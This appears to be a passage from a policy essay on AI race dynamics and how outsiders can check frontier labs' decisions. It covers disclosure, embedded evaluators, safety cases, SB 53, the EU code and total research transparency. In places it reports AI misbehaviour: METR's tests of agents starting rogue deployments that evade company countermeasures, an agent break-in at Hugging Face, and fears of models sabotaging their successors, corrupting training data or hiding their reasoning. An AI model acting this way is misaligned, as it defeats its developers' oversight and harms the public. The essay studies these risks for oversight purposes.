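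No one knows whether openness would reduce enmity by that much, or at all. A company might reveal goals that alarm its rivals, such as dominating the industry, which would give them more reason to hurry.

### Knowing what a rival intends

In all these models, companies learn only how capable their rivals are. A company that publishes its reasoning tells rivals other things, such as what would make it stop, how much it would mind losing and what it thinks of them. This information can change how a rival behaves even if the rival's estimate of everyone's capabilities stays the same.

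Larkspur and Brightwater are again in a close race, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and full enmity. Suppose Larkspur announces that it will keep its safety level at 0.8 whatever happens, and Brightwater believes it. Brightwater can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, so it no longer has to drop nearly all its precautions, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 40%. But Larkspur loses, so it would make this promise only if it cared more about avoiding disaster than the model assumes.

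If both companies promised complete safety and kept their promises, Larkspur would win and there would be no disaster. But Brightwater could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8. So Larkspur would want to promise restraint only as long as Brightwater showed the same, and it would need a way to check. If Larkspur published the promise, Brightwater would know what it gains by cooperating, but that wouldn't prove that either company was sincere.

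False beliefs about a rival may do more damage than true ones. The Larkspur memo says that Brightwater would not pause if Larkspur did. If this is wrong, and Brightwater secretly holds the same false belief about Larkspur, both companies are racing because of a mistake. Either could correct the other's belief by publishing the conditions under which it would pause.

### Would rivals race anyway?

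Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder. In the AI Futures Project essay, he says he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless, and that a serious slowdown would require international coordination. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American labs are doing even if the American public doesn't, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate how much disclosure would help China. In his view, most of what a company published would be information that spies and hackers had already found, or material such as safety arguments that doesn't help anyone build AI faster.

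The comparison with Stalin is a good argument against hiding a project from a country's own legislators to keep it from a foreign power. It is less persuasive about timing and detail, because spies may deliver information late and their governments may not believe them. An official publication is more reliable and reaches everyone at once.

Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can has become less convincing since April 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some training. A company that has chosen to slow down can speed up again if it learns that a competitor is about to overtake it.

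A commenter on the essay pointed out that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo's proposals might show these companies which research directions work and help them raise money. If some of the ten thousand outside researchers with access to a company's model passed on its outputs, rivals might also be able to train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Another commenter replied that a closer race among American companies would be a problem only if it made them spend less on safety. He added that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss it as hype.

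The first commenter also worried that companies with good security might be the ones that take safety most seriously. In that case, a disclosure rule would help reckless companies learn from careful ones, which would have kept more of their work secret.

These are serious objections to giving thousands of people access to internal models, and to publishing detailed measurements that hint at how a company got its results. They are much weaker objections to publishing reasons, because Larkspur's explanation of when it would pause wouldn't help Brightwater train a model.

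### The case for keeping a lead

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States should build a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate them. It points out that as of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed if the United States is well ahead.

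Bostrom's six-month example supports this, since a leader can use a large lead to make its system safe. But the leader has to be free to slow down. If OpenAI and Google are close behind Anthropic, a two-year American lead over China gives Anthropic little room to pause by itself. The American companies would have to coordinate, or their government would have to make them slow down.

A large lead can also make the country behind more reckless. In the model Emery-Xu and colleagues describe in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up, but when hostility is high, a larger gap increases the risk. Anthropic describes a contest between democracies and an authoritarian government over who will set the rules for the world, which sounds more like high hostility. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that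 racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing therefore overestimate what it achieves.

Even someone who accepts Anthropic's case for a lead needn't conclude that companies should hide their strategic reasoning. Anthropic attributes the lead mainly to computer chips. It says Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation of American models. Its remedies are tighter controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Publishing an essay about when Anthropic would stop training would not give a Chinese lab the chips it lacks.

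Anthropic also published its own strategic reasoning to make this case. It said that 2026 would probably be the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, and readers in Beijing could see that forecast too. If published forecasts dangerously speed up rivals, this one was likely to do so. Anthropic presumably thought that persuading American policymakers was worth the risk, and the same argument could also defend publishing reasons that are less flattering to the company.

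*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to make developers more secretive, which makes public debate about the risks harder. The public would then know least about the companies' decisions during a race, when those decisions would be most dangerous.

### One company or all of them

If only one company discloses its capabilities, it helps its rivals without learning anything in return. OpenAI did this when it published its perplexity figures. Under a rule requiring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all to disclose, each would have learned something from the others.

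A disclosure rule for all companies would also protect candid ones from losing business. If only Larkspur publishes an estimate of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, nervous customers may move to Brightwater, even if Brightwater's models are more dangerous. If both have to publish one, customers can compare the estimates.

But a rule also lets all the companies see how close they are to each other, as in the last column of the table. If the race is close and highly decisive, requiring everyone to publish test scores every week could be worse than letting one company publish its own. A rule about reasons, safety evidence and conditions for pausing would be less dangerous in this way, and it could require companies to report the most sensitive capability figures only to evaluators.

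Bostrom thought that a single lab that shared its research for altruistic reasons would probably speed up the whole field. A rule requiring every company to share its science and code could speed progress up or slow it down, because it would also reduce the profits from new ideas, and companies might then invest less in research. Even if progress slowed, the remaining companies would be closer together in the race.

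A national rule can't bind foreign companies, so an American law might make Anthropic, Google and OpenAI equally open with each other while Chinese labs read everything and published only what they liked. This is a reason to restrict what the law makes public about methods. It is a weak reason to exempt safety arguments, because Chinese labs would do little harm by copying them and might make their own models safer.

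A leader in the race can also use its knowledge to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader can offer only what it has kept private, so a country hoping for such a pact might want to keep some harmless discoveries secret for now.

### The weekend everyone agreed

In September 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies told each other publicly that they wanted to slow down. On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them,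 but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately. He also called for common limits among companies in democratic countries and for attempts to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Altman soon replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote, "Dario is right" (both quoted in Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

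In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where both racing and pacing are stable, statements like these could matter a lot. If each chief executive had wanted to slow down but assumed the others would refuse, they had now learned otherwise. Amodei's reasons may have helped, because he pointed to a break-in that the other companies already knew about and could judge for themselves. His rivals may not have been very surprised, though, since 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement about pacing in July.

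But Altman and Musk risked little by agreeing. A company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down, so it would have good reason to say that Amodei was right. Neither reply that Brewster quotes mentions how much slower the companies should go or how anyone would check. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far they would go in imposing new limits. By the following Wednesday, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. Karpf doubted even Amodei's commitment, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

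Some action followed, including the White House Accord and Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. It isn't clear that the exchange caused these steps, because the break-ins had given governments and companies separate reasons to act. Amodei had said from the start that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. By November he was proposing a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

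The exchange is somewhat better evidence about the fear that disclosure makes rivals hurry. Amodei had announced that AI was advancing drastically faster and had begun to speed up its own development, news that might have led rivals to speed up too. His main rivals responded by publicly calling for a slower pace. It is harder to tell whether they also slowed down in private, because a company that had just decided to speed up could have posted the same replies.

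## Ways to let outsiders check without publishing everything

A company can let outsiders check its decisions without publishing every memo. The ways to do this differ in how much outsiders learn, how soon, and who decides what to withhold. Many cover only the evidence about risk and leave out the reasons for a decision.

Suppose Larkspur has trained a model far better than anything it sells. Its executives decide to use it for the company's own research but not release it, because Larkspur's safeguards against misuse aren't ready, preparing a release would take engineers away from research, and Brightwater could train its own models on whatever Larkspur's model wrote for customers. Two safety researchers object that a model Larkspur doesn't trust with customers shouldn't be helping to build the next one, but the executives overrule them.

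The table shows what outsiders would learn about this decision, starting with the least open arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who learns something | When | Who can withhold | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's questionnaire | A few evaluators, then the public in outline | During a set review | Company | How the model behaves, and the reasons only if an evaluator asks |
| Embedded evaluators | A few evaluators, then the public in outline | Evaluators at once, the public months later | Company, within agreed limits | Evaluators could hear the reasons and the objection |
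| Risk report or safety case | The public | Usually after the decision | Company | Why Larkspur thinks internal use is safe |
| Delayed publication | The public | Months or years later | Whoever sets the rule | Possibly everything, but too late to change it |
| Protected whistleblowing | Officials | When an employee reports | Employee | The objection |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | About every three months | Company, on listed grounds | A summary of the risks from internal use |
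| EU code of practice | EU officials, then the public in summary | Around release | Company, in the public summary | Why Larkspur accepts the risk, if the code covers the model |
| Public safety case and wide access | The public and 10,000 researchers | While Larkspur uses the model | Company | The model's abilities, the safety case and staff criticism |
| Public release before reuse | Every user | Before the model helps build another | Company, but it can't hide the model | What the model can do |
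| Total research transparency | The public | Almost at once | Nobody, apart from weights and some data | The model and the research, but not the executives' discussions |

### METR's questionnaire

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 to find out whether they could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, the models' written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

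METR collected much of the private information with a questionnaire. Cotra, who helped run the process, writes in her blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to plan its argument before asking anything, because each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

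Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small team at METR could discuss all of it. In a related exercise, a single METR employee tested one company's defences from the inside and had to hide his progress from his manager for three weeks.

The companies couldn't veto the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could have quietly dropped out before approving the release of its information, and a company with something to hide would have had the most reason to do so. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relationships with the companies.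 METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these terms helps readers decide how much to rely on them.

At Larkspur, METR would have known about the hidden model and could have tested it. It could easily have justified asking about the weak safeguards, but it would have struggled to connect the engineers' workload with misalignment, so it might never have heard that reason. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so its public report might not have revealed what Larkspur had decided.

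### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because a misaligned model that the company is still using privately could sabotage its successor. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

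Six days after Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced that it would work with the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe training, speak to employees and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. They could therefore learn the reasons for those decisions as well as the test results. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

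An evaluator who hopes to keep a large contract also has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks her to be. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

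In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't share everything with the public because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

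This power to redact mattered in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. The team estimated a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests. To decide which estimate to believe, readers would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

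In late November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for these redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter dated 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, saying that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

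Evaluators whom Anthropic invited have seen evidence that an elected committee hasn't. Anthropic may reasonably fear leaks, but White didn't say whether the MPs could read the evidence in confidence. If companies refuse even confidential access, they can't claim that elected representatives are checking their reasons on the public's behalf.

#### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but if assessors find that OpenAI shouldn't be using a model at all, it lets the company keep using the model before the public learns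 of the finding.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

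The fourth organisation, Apollo, will send six people for four months to check safety claims, for example that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or refute specific claims like this and report the result publicly. This suits strategic reasoning well, because a decision usually depends on a few such claims. If Larkspur's executives say their monitor would catch the model sabotaging research, an evaluator can test that.

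*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal.

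The rule about employees matters a great deal for strategic reasoning, because people often give their real reasons in conversation. An Apollo evaluator at Larkspur might hear all three reasons and the two researchers' objection over lunch, but she could publish them only if Larkspur confirmed them or she found them in, say, a memo. Employees may speak more freely if the evaluator can't simply quote them. But the evaluator could then understand the decision well while the public learned only that somebody had looked into it.

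Mowshowitz approved of the four organisations and welcomed the pilots, but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed. Apollo's own description of its access as "scoped" supports this view, because an evaluator who can look only where the company has agreed may miss problems nobody thought of.

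### Risk reports and safety cases

A company that publishes a risk report can show outside reviewers more than it shows the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report. METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The internal review is especially useful because it can show what the company's own staff doubted.

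Many companies publish much less than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in how xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and others disclosed their risk assessments. Even the highest-graded companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, got only a C+ overall. The index is a year old and noted that some of the weaker companies were improving.

In November 2026 OpenAI committed to safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review matters because companies have often used new models internally by default and made a formal decision only about release. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Larkspur would have to state why it was safe to use the model internally. How much outsiders gain depends on how much of that argument the company publishes.

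A safety case needn't explain why a company wants to use its model in a particular way or which alternatives it rejected. If Larkspur published one, readers would learn about its monitor and its test results. They might also notice that the company trusted its monitor to catch sabotage but didn't trust its safeguards to stop customers from misusing the model, and ask why. But they wouldn't learn about the engineers or Brightwater. Larkspur could fix this by publishing a short statement of the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and any objections from its safety staff.

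### Delayed publication and whistleblowing

Some reasons are sensitive only for a while. Once Larkspur has released a better model, Brightwater gains little from reading why Larkspur withheld the old one. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be far too long for decisions about AI, but Larkspur could publish its reasons when it released the model's successor or after a year, whichever came first.

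Readers might suspect that Larkspur had rewritten its reasons before publishing them. It can rule this out with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. Larkspur could publish the hash on the day of the decision and the document later, and anyone could check that they matched. Larkspur could still write a misleading document, but executives would have to write it before they knew how the decision would turn out, which would make it harder to invent a flattering story afterwards.

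Delayed disclosure comes too late to stop a decision, so employees need a faster way to report dangers. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and tell them how their report is being handled. These rules don't cover employees who go to the press, as Axios's sources did in November.

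Larkspur's two researchers could use this protection if they reasonably believed the model posed such a danger. Their claim to it would be weaker if they merely thought the executives had weighed the risks badly, which is a much more common disagreement. Officials who received their report might also learn far less about the executives' answer than about the objection itself.

### What the law requires

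SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they check their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish it with a justification within 30 days. Developers must therefore publish some of their reasons as well as evidence, but only their reasons for a general policy.

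Developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. For models they use internally, they send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and citizens can't use the state's public records law to obtain it. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is close to the kind of public rule for secrecy that Thompson recommends, because legislators debated the grounds for withholding and people can campaign to change them. But the company still decides what counts as a trade secret, and it can apply that label to embarrassing facts.

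New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act also creates an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring companies to explain their strategic reasoning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the European AI Office a detailed justification of why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must also say under what conditions that justification would fail and how they decided to go ahead. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules in the Act.

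The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. If the Act doesn't, Larkspur could avoid the EU's questions by keeping the model private.

Under current laws, California officials would get a summary of the risks posed by Larkspur's hidden model, perhaps a few months after the company started using it. The public could read Larkspur's general procedure for such decisions, but might not learn that the company had made one.

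Congress hasn't yet passed a comparable law. Legislators have the FRONTIER Act, the draft that Anthropic promised to revise, and the five principles that Amodei proposed on 30 November. He wants a law to make companies assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the development of the most advanced models and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

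The first three principles would give outsiders more information, while the other two would limit what companies can do. A legal requirement for embedded evaluators would largely answer Karpf's objection that a company can ask them to leave. None of the five principles directly covers publishing the reasons for a decision, but an evaluator with legal rights could demand those reasons from Larkspur, and the law could stop executives from redacting an answer just because rivals would find it interesting.

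### Public access to the model

Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals would let outsiders see much more. Ten thousand researchers could test Larkspur's hidden model, anyone could read its safety case and test scores, and the two researchers could criticise the decision on social media without asking permission. In the AI Futures Project essay, he says he wants the public to be able to observe and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Those decisions include whether the company's lawyers and communications staff may use its own system against its critics.

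He is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular remedy. His remedies would still leave some commercial reasons hidden. Larkspur could publish an honest safety case without mentioning its worries about Brightwater. But an employee who was free to comment might mention them, so letting employees comment is one of the few proposals that would reveal dissent while a decision still mattered.

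In December 2026 Patel proposed a simpler rule, under which no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He was amending Amodei's idea of a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel's rule wouldn't force companies to release every model. Companies could take time to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

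Patel makes the same argument as Larkspur's two researchers. He says a model that is too dangerous for customers is far too dangerous to build its successor, because the successor will be able to do everything people fear from the current model and more. He also thinks the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. If the company's monitors can't catch someone making a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data.

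Comparing staff with the public isn't quite fair, because they create different dangers. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with a few careful researchers but disastrous with a terrorist. Patel is right that weak monitoring is a problem in both places, but a company might have good reasons to trust its staff more than strangers. His rule would then force the company to either release a dangerous model or leave a useful one unused until its safeguards improved.

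His rule would still let millions of users find out for themselves what the model does, which no summary can do. They might miss faults that appear only when it does AI research, especially if the public version refuses to do any. Outsiders also wouldn't learn the executives' reasons, but they would have less need to, because Larkspur could no longer choose to use the model only for research. It would have to prepare a release, however busy its engineers were, or keep the model from working on its successor.

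### Total research transparency

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 proposal by Kokotajlo and his colleagues for a slowdown agreed by the United States and China, goes much further. The two countries would inspect each other's data centres. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes what it calls total research transparency, under which anyone could see nearly all frontier AI research almost immediately, including algorithms and code.

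AI companies would do their research in special data centres with three databases:

- An opaque database would hold model weights, some training data and other sensitive material. No human could look at it directly.
- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code and the models' written reasoning.
- A public database would hold whatever anyone had asked to see from the transparent one, and a log of researchers' activities.

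The data centres could send out only about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for this capacity at auction. Such a limit makes stealing a model harder, but not impossible. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief who could use the whole connection would need about twelve days to send them out. The thief would also have to disguise the weights as something else, because all outgoing data would also go into a public database.

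Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres and experiment on the latest models with the same access as the companies' own researchers. A university laboratory would then have far more access than any embedded evaluator has today.

The plan's main purpose is to help governments and companies make better decisions. AI regulators now have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. With open research, academics and rival companies could point out flaws in a safety case, and officials could read many competing analyses. The plan also aims to make it harder for a company or government to hide secret loyalties in a model.

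They think openness would also weaken the incentive to race. Companies compete partly through secret algorithms, so each has a reason to explore methods that make a model more capable but harder to monitor. If every company could copy such a method as soon as one tried it, none would gain a lasting advantage. This is the opposite of Bostrom's worry that sharing methods tightens a race, but it depends on governments limiting how fast everybody could improve, as they would under the deal. A company that fell behind then couldn't copy the leader and speed past it. Without those limits, Bostrom's worry would still apply.

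#### A milder version

The supplement also describes filtered transparency. Researchers would work inside a security boundary, and American and Chinese auditors would write reports, which both sides could redact before publication. Outsiders would have to hope that a fairly small group had noticed every mistaken assumption. A third option would keep researchers from leaving the site or communicating with anyone outside, so they couldn't pass on new algorithms.

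The plan gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects: 67% under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency, and 14% if researchers couldn't leave. On these figures, filtered transparency would leak about 70% as much as total transparency, because researchers can carry ideas out in their heads. If the guesses are right, choosing total over filtered transparency adds less danger than it seems to. But the plan says its authors aren't security experts, and changing a few assumptions could change the comparison.

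#### Support and objections

Cotra, who had spent months on questionnaires and redactions, welcomed the idea in Planned Obsolescence. Outsiders would no longer need to guess in advance which facts would matter, and could discuss them with anyone from the first day. Vague but useful rules would also be easier to enforce. For example, several companies have said they don't want to put too much pressure on their models' written reasoning during training, since this could teach models to hide what they are thinking. If everyone could see the training, researchers at rival companies could say when a company had applied too much pressure.

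Still, Cotra called the proposal "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property. The United States would also lose a large part of its lead over China, although another large part comes from computing power. She expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors like METR.

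The objection about American power is strongest if the United States acts alone. Under Plan A, China would open its research too and accept the same limits, so Americans would get some security in return for giving up their lead. But many officials would rather keep the lead, and the supplement itself says that leading companies and much of the executive branch will probably oppose the idea. It also says that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, because they couldn't hide the results.

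A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on huge data centres of little use. The commenter wanted to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, though he was open to stricter measures if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm.

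The number of hidden chips gives a rough idea of how efficient an algorithm would have to be to make a secret project dangerous. Plan A predicts that governments would find 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If one secret project somehow got all the rest, it would have about one sixty-sixth of the computing power of the declared data centres, and with the same algorithms it would be far behind. But a breakthrough that cut the necessary computing power a hundredfold could still let it build something very dangerous, even if the declared data centres could do more. Plan A therefore tries to slow the discovery of new algorithms, which is at least as important as deciding whether to publish them.

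Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly use it and neither could be sure that the other hadn't. Publishing the algorithm would spread the danger much more widely, but keeping it secret might not keep their agreement stable either.

Under total research transparency, outsiders would learn about Larkspur's model during its training and could run their own experiments on it. Brightwater could study Larkspur's methods directly, so the fear of copying would no longer be much of a reason to keep the model private. But the plan covers only research, so the executives could still meet privately to discuss the engineers' time and overrule the two researchers. Outsiders would have to infer the executives' reasons from what the company did next.
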